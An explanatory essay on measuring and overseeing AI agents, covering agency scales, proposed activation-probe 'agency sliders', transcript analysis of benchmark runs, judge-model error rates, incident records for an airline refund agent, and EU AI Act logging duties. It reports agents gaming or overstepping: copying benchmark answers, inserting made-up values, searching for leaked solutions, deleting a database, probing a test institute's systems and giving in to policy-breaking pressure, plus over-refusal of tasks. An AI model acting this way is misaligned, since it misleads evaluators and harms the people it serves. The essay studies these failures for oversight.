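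Different scales can also give the same agent very different levels. The refund agent that needs approval for every payment is at level 4 of 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, if the clerk counts as the user, but around level 1 or 2 on Toh and Jain's scale from 0 to 4. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one on which level 1 means that a system can do a single automated task. An agent that only pays refunds might be at the bottom of that scale even if it works unsupervised. A contract that allows "level 3 at most" therefore has to name its scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

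### A legal ceiling on agency

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) go further and propose measuring agency inside the model. They define agency more broadly than Feng and colleagues do and divide it into three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how firmly a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking. Goal persistence is how hard it keeps trying when it meets obstacles.

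To measure them, Boddy and Joseph propose linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. For goal persistence, researchers would collect activations from tasks that take several steps and train a probe to find a direction, v, associated with persistence. A second probe would read the current level. To change that level, software would adjust the model's internal state, h, while it runs:

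h ← h + αv

It would vary α until the reading reached a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". They expect deception to be harder against the sliders than against checks on a model's output, because the sliders act on the model's internal state.

Regulators could then require tests before release and set lower limits on agency in sensitive fields such as critical infrastructure. Insurers could charge more for systems with high agency. The law would forbid further development or deployment of systems above a hard ceiling.

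No one has shown that the sliders work. Earlier research used such probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Boddy and Joseph report no experiment on the three dimensions of agency and acknowledge that their approach needs empirical validation. It is unclear whether persistence in debugging code and persistence in evading a security block would appear as the same direction in the model. The probes would also miss limits outside the model, such as a payment cap in the scaffold.

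Another problem with the ceiling is that some persistence is useful. Rabanser and colleagues give an agent credit for robustness if it retries a failed search or finds another source. An agent that looks for a way around a blocked command is doing something similar, and a low ceiling on persistence could suppress both. A model trained to stay under the ceiling might also learn to produce low readings without changing its behaviour, much as penalising detected cheating can make cheating harder to detect.

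### The limits of a longer list

Using more measures requires more testing. The reliability tests need about a dozen runs of each task, counting repeats, five rewordings and disturbances, while an ordinary leaderboard may use one. Kapoor and colleagues skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as all their other runs combined. Small companies and public bodies will often have to rely on developers' figures.

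Those developers can choose which figures to advertise. If a buyer compares five equally good vendors on twelve unrelated measures, each vendor has a 93% chance of coming first on at least one (1 − 0.8¹²). In his review of GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi describes OpenAI's launch charts as somewhat selected to flatter its models and notes that some show no competitors.

Measures with the same name can also come from different tests. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed five figures on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra within hours. OpenAI changed the model's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, and said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of performance. Artificial Analysis put the same model's hallucination rate at 51%. The two organizations used different tests, so both figures could be right, but a customer who saw only the 2% figure would get a very different impression of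 the model from one who saw only the 51% figure. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to publish the same measures from the same tests, whether or not the results are flattering.

Someone also has to choose the measures, the minimums and the weights. Publishing the scores separately lets each airline make those choices, but passengers harmed by a wrong refusal have no say. That is a reason for the law to set some minimums, even if it leaves the weights to deployers.

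A list of measures covers only what its designers thought of, and this limit is the hardest to remove. Rabanser and colleagues match three well-known failures, including a coding agent from Replit that deleted a production database, to metrics that could have given warning, but they did so after the failures had happened. A table of accuracy, cost, consistency and guessing would have had no column for the attempt by AISI's agent to break into the institute's own testing systems.

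## Reading the transcripts of test runs

Transcripts can reveal behavior that nobody thought to measure. In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues argued that credibly evaluating agents requires log analysis, the systematic reading of transcripts by people or models. They do not claim that log analysis is enough on its own.

### Three questions that a score leaves open

Someone who deploys an agent because of its score assumes that the score reflects what the agent can do, that this ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent got its results in an acceptable way. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of transcripts, compared their findings with reports from METR, AISI and others, and found that each assumption is sometimes wrong.

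A score can overstate or understate capability. In tests of web research, some agents came across the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face, noted in their reasoning that it was for testing AI systems, and copied the answers. Conversely, researchers at the laboratory Transluce raised performance on a hacking benchmark by 10% just by installing Python packages that its default scaffold lacked. A scoring bug in METR's tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* gives such errors as one reason the institute reviews transcripts as well as pass rates. In a review of 6,390 transcripts, AISI found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks, entering its refusals in the tool meant for submitting answers.

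An agent's capability may not carry over to real use. On web-navigation benchmarks, pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) hold agents back even as their other skills improve. A company that sees this in the transcripts can predict where its own agent will get stuck. In one set of hacking tests, performance kept rising with the logarithm of the tokens used, up to 50 million, so a test with a small token budget understates what a well-funded attacker could do. Transcripts can also show progress before scores do. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark that agents almost always failed, some agents wrote tests for their own code, and those runs got more of the intermediate steps right.

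An agent may reach a correct result in an unacceptable way. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of web agents working under a written policy, in which the agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. In one of METR's coding tasks, o3 searched the metadata for a leaked solution and didn't find one, and a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish that run from an honest failure.

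To call a route unacceptable, someone has to write down what an acceptable one looks like. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) does this with checklists. For a research question about a Formula 1 race, the 12 items included whether the agent looked up the season's calendar and whether it used a code tool to add up the drivers' points. GPT-4.1-mini followed 97% of the checklist, weighted by importance, but got the answer wrong. GPT-4.1 got it right but scored only 84%, because it added the points without the tool. The study covered just 20 questions, and GPT-4.1 was also the judge, but it shows that an agent can follow nearly all of a checklist and still get the answer wrong, or skip a step and get it right.

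### What a transcript has to contain

Kirgis and colleagues divide a transcript into inputs, an execution loop and outputs, and they want the grader's decision kept with the outputs. Different questions need different parts. For the refund agent, the division might look like this:

| Part | Contents | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The airline's rules, the passenger's message, the tools and their limits | Whether the agent broke a rule or took a forbidden shortcut |
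| Execution loop | Reasoning, tool calls, results and error messages | What the agent did, including good steps in a failed run |
| Outputs | The reply, the payment and the reason the run ended | Whether a time or cost limit caused the failure |
| Grader's decision | What the grader saw, its marking rules and its verdict | Whether the mark was right, and which behaviours go with success |

The model's inputs are often the hardest part to reconstruct, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add instructions. Error messages are also worth keeping. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a safety benchmark whose error messages included a folder named "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test. Researchers noticed this only later.

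*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 90 studies and found that logging systems may record operations in detail but leave gaps in their records of permissions and reasoning. If the airline logs every payment but not the agent's payment limit at the time, nobody can tell afterwards whether a 400-euro refund broke a rule. Even a complete transcript is useful only if the agent hasn't tampered with it and the agent's stated reasoning matches its actual reasoning.

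### From a question to a count

Suppose the airline wants to know whether its refund agent pays before it has checked the passenger's identity. Kirgis and colleagues recommend four steps.

The airline first chooses which of the three questions to ask, because that determines how much proof it needs. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, and the main danger is missing them. To show that a behaviour lowers the success rate, the airline needs labels with few false positives and few false negatives.

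It then checks that the transcripts contain enough to answer the question, in this case the identity rule and every tool call in order.

The third step is to write a rubric, a set of plain-language instructions for deciding whether a transcript shows the behaviour. The airline might begin with "Did the agent check identity?" and read some examples. It would soon find awkward cases, such as an agent that asks for a passport number but never compares it with the booking, and revise the rubric to cover them. A model can then apply the rubric to all the transcripts. People label a separate sample to measure how often the model is right, because a rubric will usually work well on the examples used to write it.

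Finally, the airline compares the labels with the outcomes. Suppose the agent passes 475 of 500 test runs, and it skipped the check in 95 of the passes and 5 of the failures. Its pass rate is then 95% both without the check (95 of 100 runs) and with it (380 of 400), so skipping the check makes no difference to the score. If a behaviour such as cheating turns up almost only in failed runs, it can't have inflated the score much, though it may still be a safety concern.

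Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of AISI, CAISI and METR, divide the work into seven steps: define the purpose, organise the logs in a database, explore them, sharpen the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is any automatic method for finding a pattern in transcripts, from a keyword search to a language model with a rubric. The two methods agree on most points, but the seven-step guide covers the reading that comes before the rubric at greater length. It suggests looking first at odd cases, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps, or agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. CAISI endorses the guide in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

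Its worked example begins with unexpectedly low scores on a hacking benchmark. The researchers read some of the failed runs and saw agents refusing steps they called too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed many refusals because models phrase them differently. The researchers then had a model sort each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 labelled transcripts, the model chose the right category 99% of the time.

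That figure probably overstates how well the scanner works. A single researcher supplied the labels, and refusals are among the easier behaviours to recognise. The team also changed the definition of an indirect refusal after reviewing the scanner's results on the validation set, and then tested the new version on the same set. Kirgis and colleagues advise using fresh examples for such a test.

The guide also describes how scanners fail in practice. Some start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and some report things that aren't there. The guide recommends asking scanners to explain their reasoning and cite particular messages before giving a verdict, which makes both errors easier to catch.

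Two tools handle much of this reading. Docent, from Transluce, applies a user's rubric to thousands of transcripts and helps refine the rubric. Inspect Scout is an open-source library that Meridian Labs developed with AISI for building and validating scanners. Wang and colleagues found that open-source software is most mature for recording what agents do, and that tools for analysing the records tend to be specialised.

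### The airline study

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on τ-bench Airline, the customer-service benchmark. A language model plays the passenger, and the agent has to follow the airline's written policy while it looks up and changes bookings. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers began with tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read transcripts of failed runs, together with the policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The researchers checked every task by hand.

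They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In eight, the instructions were ambiguous, and in another eight the database or the grading was wrong. In the other nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel. On average, the models succeeded on all five attempts at 20.8% of the full set of tasks and 40.0% of the tasks without faults. The average on the 25 faulty tasks must therefore have been about 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0), so half of the benchmark provided almost no information about the models' ability.

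Removing tasks because agents fail them would raise any average, so the result depends on whether these tasks are faulty. There is good evidence that most are, because a separate review at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on the first list. However, the rubric covered only failed runs, so it could not detect tasks that let bad work pass. The score on a fully repaired benchmark could therefore be somewhat lower than 40%.

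The check by hand was necessary because both models flagged sound tasks as faulty. Judged against the researchers' own labels, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged nine sound ones. Deleting everything GPT-5 flagged would have removed nearly half of the sound tasks.

In 13 of the study's 25 sound tasks, the simulated passenger presses the agent for something the policy forbids, such as an undeserved refund or upgrade. A model read the transcripts to find the runs in which the agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores for succeeding on all five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, which is relevant to choosing between them.

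Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate the factor of four precisely, and both models are now old. Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they write that some models "would likely degrade catastrophically" with real customers, since the study didn't include any. But an airline choosing between these two agents would have had a good reason to prefer Gemini, and the scores alone would not have shown it. Transcripts are a good source of ideas for what to measure next, and once someone has thought of persuasion, the airline can measure it and add a column to its table.

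### Shortcuts and broken tests on a large leaderboard

On a larger scale, Kapoor and colleagues used Docent to search 1,634 of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's transcripts, drawn from three benchmarks. In eight runs on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the correct answer in a published dataset or paper, although some then decided not to use it. On CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers, one agent couldn't get a script to run, so it edited the file to insert made-up values.

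In about 40% of failed tasks, agents had run into at least one obstacle in their environment that wasn't their fault, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles may not have caused all of the failures, since agents also met obstacles in some successful runs.

Agents that checked their own work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking probably helps, but easier tasks may also give an agent more opportunity to check. Wang and colleagues warn against inferring causes from such correlations. They point to experiments in which researchers change one suspected step, rerun the rest of the task and see whether the result changes.

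One of the leaderboard's own scaffolds for τ-bench, taken from the benchmark's official repository, included real test tasks among the worked examples it gave to agents. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this in the transcripts after they had paid for the runs, and they excluded the scaffold's results. Their examples of costly errors come from the same scaffold, including one in which the agent charged $2,010 to a passenger with a budget of $1,000. The leak makes the scaffold's accuracy meaningless, but the overcharge is still evidence that agents can make such errors, though not of how often they do.

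Kapoor and colleagues also had Docent's flags checked by hand. For three rubrics, people agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, in samples of 31 to 49 transcripts. The researchers did not measure how many cases Docent missed, because that would have meant reading long transcripts it had not flagged. The counts of shortcuts are therefore best read as minimums.

### How well models read transcripts

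In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error. They built scanners for four faults that can spoil a benchmark, ran them with two mid-priced models and compared the results with human labels.

| Fault in the test | GPT-5.4: found | GPT-5.4: false alarms | Sonnet 4.6: found | Sonnet 4.6: false alarms |
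|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can get at the answer | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| Agent can guess the answer | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Answer format is unclear | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| Tools are broken | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

The scanners found real problems. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent was supposed to run three scripts and read the labels off the resulting graph, but the plotting code already contained the labels. In another, the grader accepted "blue" and rejected "light blue". But no scanner was consistently reliable, and the two models often disagreed. The estimates are also rough because faults were rare, and the interval for GPT-5.4 on broken tools ran from 42% to 100%. The human graders could see the scanners' verdicts, which may have inflated the measured agreement. Mohl and colleagues didn't try to maximize performance, so a scanner built for a single benchmark might do better.

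What the judge reads matters as much as which model it is. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk and inserted known errors into correct runs, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Some of these errors left the final reply unchanged. A small model that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with such errors, depending on the type of error, but it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, so it was not detecting the errors. When the same model read every step with instructions to check each one, it caught all of these errors and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs.

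It did much worse on the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some of the replies. The model caught one of the four every time, but it flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs. The errors were artificial and the models small, so the percentages won't transfer to other systems, but any airline could run the same comparison with correct versions.

A judge's error rates on one agent may not hold for another, even at the same refund desk. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that these rates can depend on the transcripts the judge reads. If the airline replaces its agent with one that writes longer or more confident explanations, it should have people label a new random sample before relying on the old judge.

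### A hundred bad runs in a million

Suppose an airline has a million transcripts, and in 100 of them the agent did something seriously wrong. A detector with 90% recall catches 90 of the 100. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 transcripts, that adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or about 0.9%, are correct.

The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

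precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of transcripts that are bad, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. When π is tiny, f determines almost everything. Raising the recall from 90% to 100% would add ten correct flags and leave all 9,999 false ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

A small validation set isn't enough to confirm a false-alarm rate that low. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean transcripts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so confirming a rate of 0.009% takes about 33,000 clean transcripts. Mohammadi's 100 correct runs are consistent with a rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of the runs at a real refund desk were faulty, the judge's precision there could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

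The detector is still useful for finding cases. It reduces a million transcripts to about 10,000, and one in 112 of those is bad, compared with one in 10,000 before. At five minutes each, people could read the flagged transcripts in about 840 hours. A second detector with the same error rates would leave 81 bad transcripts and about 100 innocent ones if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. They probably wouldn't be, because two models are likely to misclassify the same transcripts.

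Counting bad runs is much harder than finding them. The airline could estimate how many there are by subtracting the false alarms it expects from the number of flagged runs, then dividing by the difference between the recall and the false-alarm rate. With the right rates, this gives 100. But if the true false-alarm rate is 1.1% and the airline believes it is 1%, the estimate is about 1,220, roughly 12 times the true number.

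Kirgis and colleagues suggest that rare events such as database deletions will be easy to check by hand. This is true of deletions because few harmless runs contain the command. But a detector for a vaguer behaviour, such as misleading a passenger, could easily have a false-alarm rate of 1% or more, and checking the flagged runs would then be most of the work.

False alarms are also a much smaller problem in a test than in a year of live traffic. With 500 test runs, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about five extra transcripts to read. But a small test may contain no bad runs. Mohl and colleagues calculate that people who catch 80% of faults must read about 75 transcripts without finding a fault before they can be confident that fewer than 5% are faulty. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a fault rate of one in 10,000 with a detector that catches 90% of faults would take about 33,000 transcripts.

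### Objections to reading transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections. One is that evaluators should fix the tests so that nobody needs to read the transcripts. They agree in theory, but reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find.

The history of τ-bench supports them. Researchers had been using it since 2024 when these reviews found that about half of its airline tasks were faulty. The objection still has some force, because evaluators can find many faults without transcripts. Mohl and colleagues cite an automated auditor that caught 83.3% of the faults in one scientific benchmark without transcripts and 91.7% with them. Many of the examples in favour of log analysis also support reading transcripts while building a test, rather than every time someone uses it. Evaluators need to keep reading them because new agents may find a way through an old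 test that earlier agents missed.

Other critics hold that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds in an unexpected way has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that success that depends on a quirk of the test predicts very little.

This argument is convincing for shortcuts but weaker for harmful actions. A deleted database is an outcome too, and a better grader could check for it. A test could also catch skipped identity checks by including impostors among the passengers, although reading transcripts is often less work. The critics are right about steps that make no difference to anyone. GPT-4.1 added up the Formula 1 points correctly, and marking it down for not using the code tool makes sense only if it would get other questions wrong without the tool.

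The third objection is that model judges cost too much and bring back the same faults at a higher level, because someone then has to evaluate the judge. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a judge has to read the transcript only a few times, and that looking for a particular behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps.

Having a model read the transcripts costs much less than running the tests. The model calls behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard came to 2.5 billion tokens. At the price Kapoor and colleagues give for GPT-5's input, $1.25 per million tokens, reading them all once would cost about $3,100, compared with $40,000 for the runs. However, each new rubric may need another reading, and the people who label the validation sample will often cost more than the model.

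Model judges can be accurate on narrow questions about a transcript. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled each of 200 cases from coding agents. Model judges agreed closely with them on specific checks, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. The judges struggled to tell whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log, which can be nearly as hard as the task itself.

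A judge can also miss problems that the people who set it up did not plan for. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that took orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human readers found 23 defects in the same conversations. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But its rubric had only three categories, none of which covered shopping cart errors, and nobody had connected its scores to the check that could block a release.

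The objection is partly right, because that failure is a lot like a table with a missing column. But the company still had the conversations, so people could read them, find the 23 defects and work out why the judge had let them through. They could not have done that with only a pass rate of 100%.

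## Records of agents at work and the laws that require them

If an airline forgets to record something while testing an agent, it can run the test again, but it can't rerun the refunds the agent gave real passengers last Tuesday. Live work also has no answer key to check the agent against. If a payment goes wrong, the airline, the passenger and perhaps a court will depend on whatever records someone chose to keep at the time.

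Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a basic scheme for such records in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They define visibility as information about who uses an agent, where, how and why. They consider three ways to get it: identifiers that let others recognize which agent they are dealing with, real-time monitoring, and logs of what the agent did. More detailed versions of each are usually more intrusive.

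Later researchers have added to the scheme. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes work by Ezell and colleagues on the logs, documentation and tool information that investigators need after an incident. It also describes work by South and colleagues on delegation, which treats an agent's authority as limited in scope and revocable. Together these proposals suggest about six kinds of record.

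| Record | Contents at the refund desk | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Event log | Time and result of each database query and payment | What did the agent do, and when? |
| Full transcript | The passenger's message, the rules and data the agent retrieved, its reasoning and its reply | What did the agent have in front of it? |
| Agent identifier | The agent's name and version, and the company that runs it | Whose agent was it? |
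| Permissions and approvals | Payment limits, who set them and for how long, and each approval by a clerk | Who authorised the action? |
| Human interventions | Pauses, corrections and cancelled payments | Did anyone step in, and did it help? |
| Incident report | The harm, its cause and the remedy | Could it happen again, here or elsewhere? |

Identifiers matter most when an agent deals with outsiders. If a passenger sends her own agent to claim a refund, the airline needs to know whom that agent represents. Both sides must also record the same identifier, or nobody can match their logs afterwards.

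Some oversight happens before an agent starts work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers restricted the agent in advance, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. A log that begins with the agent's first tool call would leave out the restrictions and the planning. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers, so other workplaces may differ.

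Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, would start the record earlier, with the agent's objectives, permissions, settings and policies. They would then record at least each change of state (such as started, escalated or completed), each action, each decision to escalate and each exchange with a person. In their illustrative example, an agent drafts an email and the software asks a language model whether the condition for human approval has been met. The log contains the model's answer and reason, the request for approval, the person's reply asking for a different event date, and the agent's second draft. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether investigators could work out what went wrong from such a log.

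### A refund to the wrong person

Suppose a man writes to the airline with a booking reference, says the flight was cancelled and asks for the €280 fare to be refunded to a new bank account. The refund agent looks up the booking, confirms the cancellation and pays him. But the ticket belonged to his former flatmate, who had bought it with her own card. When she asks for her refund a week later, the airline tells her it has already paid.

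The event log has three entries: the agent read the booking at 02:14:05, read the flight's status at 02:14:09 and paid €280 at 02:14:20. The payment is marked "permitted". The log is accurate, but a reader can conclude very little from it.

**Who authorised the payment?** The agent's normal limit is €100. During a strike the day before, the duty manager raised it to €300 until midnight, and nobody reset it in the payment system. The software therefore allowed a payment that no one at the airline had authorised. The airline can discover this only if it has a record of who raised the limit, by how much and until when.

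**What did the agent see?** The transcript contains the booking data the agent received. If the data included the cardholder's name, the agent could have noticed that someone else was asking for the money. If the booking tool returned only the flight and the fare, the agent could not have noticed, and the airline's engineers need to fix the tool. This may also affect whether the airline has a claim against the agent's provider.

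**Which rule applied?** Since Monday, the airline's rules have required every refund to go to the card that paid for the ticket, but the agent was working from a saved copy of the old rules. An investigator who looks only at the current rules would conclude that the agent ignored them. The airline needs to keep both the version the agent read and the version in force that night. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a trace can record every tool call but omit the version of the policy that allowed them.

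**Could a person have stopped it?** In practice, nobody could have stopped the payment. An alert reached the night supervisor at 02:15, nearly four hours before the airline's bank sends payments out at six, but she could only pause the agent. The finance staff who could cancel payments didn't start work until eight. To establish this, the airline has to combine the alert, the staff rota, each person's powers and the bank's deadline.

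Companies often lack this last kind of evidence. Teams tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The IAPP would look for a named reviewer, the decisions that person can take, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

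Shi and DiFranzo would require approval before the refund goes out, since a later approval would record consent only after the money has gone. They would also have the checker compare the payment with the airline's own data on identity and price. A clerk who read only the agent's summary ("flight cancelled, refund due") would probably have approved this refund.

### When a log can support a legal finding

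Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a general test for this problem. It applies to yes-or-no questions about particular events that have legal consequences, such as whether an agent's authority was valid when it acted. A record is enough to answer such a question only if some procedure can derive the right answer from the record in every case the question covers.

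In symbols, if E is the record and D is the true answer, there has to be a function f such that f(E) = D. The agent could make the same three log entries on a second night, when the duty manager has extended the higher limit until morning. The payment would then be authorised. Since the log is the same on both nights, any function of it gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about one of them, however carefully the log is read.

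Janssen argues that to avoid this, a record needs both typing and the relation on which the answer depends. Typing means labelling an event with the category that the law or rule uses. The log has an entry for a "payment", while the airline's rule is about refunds to someone other than the purchaser. The relation might be whether a permission was still valid at the moment of payment, or whether one piece of information came from another.

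He applies the test to four questions:

- Did protected data leave a controlled environment?
- Could a person have intervened?
- Did an information barrier hold?
- Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it?

The information barrier is the clearest example of a missing relation. A bank may allow one agent to read confidential documents about a takeover and another to send messages to the trading desk. A breach occurs only if information from the documents reaches the traders, which a list of permitted reads and messages can't show. The bank could instead mark confidential data when an agent reads it and carry the mark over to anything derived from it. A marked message to the trading desk would then be evidence of a breach. This fails if the mark is lost, for instance when a person copies something from one screen to another or when software summarises a document without tracking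 its source.

For the refund, the payment entry would need only a few more fields: the recipient's relation to the purchaser, the version of the rules, the permission used and its expiry, and who could cancel the payment and until when. That is far less data than a full transcript. Janssen predicts that adding more log entries without types and relations will bring diminishing returns. This seems right, since the airline could log ten thousand more database queries and still not know when the higher limit expired.

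The criterion is nearly true by definition, because nobody can get an answer from a record that doesn't determine it, but it is still a useful checklist for anyone designing a log. The airline may still be able to establish the facts without such a record. Investigators can interview the duty manager and ask the bank for its deadlines, and courts regularly decide what probably happened from incomplete evidence. Janssen also allows for records that hold the relation in an equivalent form, so a log and a staff rota with matching clocks might be enough. Reconstructing one payment this way is manageable, but reconstructing every payment from a busy night would take much more work.

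Janssen claims only that types and relations are necessary. A record that has both may still be incomplete or false, and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed may still lack the facts that matter. His test does not cover fairness or robustness because they are properties of many runs. He plans an experiment in which one group of experts gets a plain action log, a second also gets a graph of where information came from, and a third gets a record with types and relations. If the first group does as well as the third, the criterion is wrong or trivial for such cases. He has not yet reported results.

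### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act includes duties to create and keep logs and to put people in charge of oversight, but none applies yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 to delay them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

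They also cover only high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate legal category but will usually count as AI systems, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the high-risk areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

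The Act therefore probably doesn't require logging for the refund agent, even for the version of the agent that pays any amount overnight. The agent has had to meet transparency rules since August 2026 because it deals with people. Other laws, such as those on accounting and data protection, may require the airline to keep or delete some of its records. The Act would treat an agent that screens applicants for cabin-crew jobs differently, because recruitment is part of employment.

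Splitting that work among several agents won't necessarily avoid the rules. The Commission's draft guidelines on linked agents cover even those that only supply data to a decision-making system, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). An agent that collects applicants' work histories could then fall under the same duties as the one that ranks the applicants.

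For the recruitment agent, four articles matter most.

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring in use. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other high-risk systems should record.

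Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the airline rents its recruitment agent and the vendor stores the logs, the airline may have none to keep. Six months is also short for disputes. An applicant who complains after eight months may find the logs gone, although she could argue that a suitable period for recruitment is longer.

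Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes draft guidance on providers' incident reports. The guidance covers what counts as serious, how to judge whether the AI system caused the harm, and when a provider becomes aware of it. Judging the cause will often require more than an event log.

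Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Janssen considers this a better basis for detailed records than Article 12, because a company that can't establish whether anyone could have intervened will struggle to prove that its oversight worked. He does not claim that the Act requires any particular format.

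None of these articles explicitly requires a company to store an agent's reasoning or a full transcript. They don't mention agent identifiers or require a record of how the agent's permissions changed or how long people had to intervene. A regulator could argue that some of this is necessary to identify risks, which is one of the purposes of logging under Article 12. A company could reply that a list of tool calls is enough, and the text doesn't clearly settle the matter.

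The transitional rules leave further gaps. A recruitment agent on the market before the duties start will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Developers change agents often, so a lot will depend on whether a new model or tool counts as a significant change. For regulated products, the Commission may also limit some duties, including logging and human oversight, where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

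A company might also make its own recruitment agent from a general office agent. The Act can then treat that company as the provider, and the amended text requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so vendors of general-purpose agents have a reason to put this prohibition in their contracts.

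### Other laws, frameworks and standards

The state frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois put their duties on developers of very large models. A company that merely uses an agent, such as one at a refund desk, has no duty under these laws to keep the agent's logs. The developer could still use those logs in reporting a critical safety incident if the company shares them.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval. This advice fits the refund case better than Article 12 does, because the disputed facts are about limits and approvals, but the framework is voluntary.

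| Instrument | What it asks for | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Event logs, at least six months' retention and effective human oversight | Binding law for high-risk systems, but not yet applicable |
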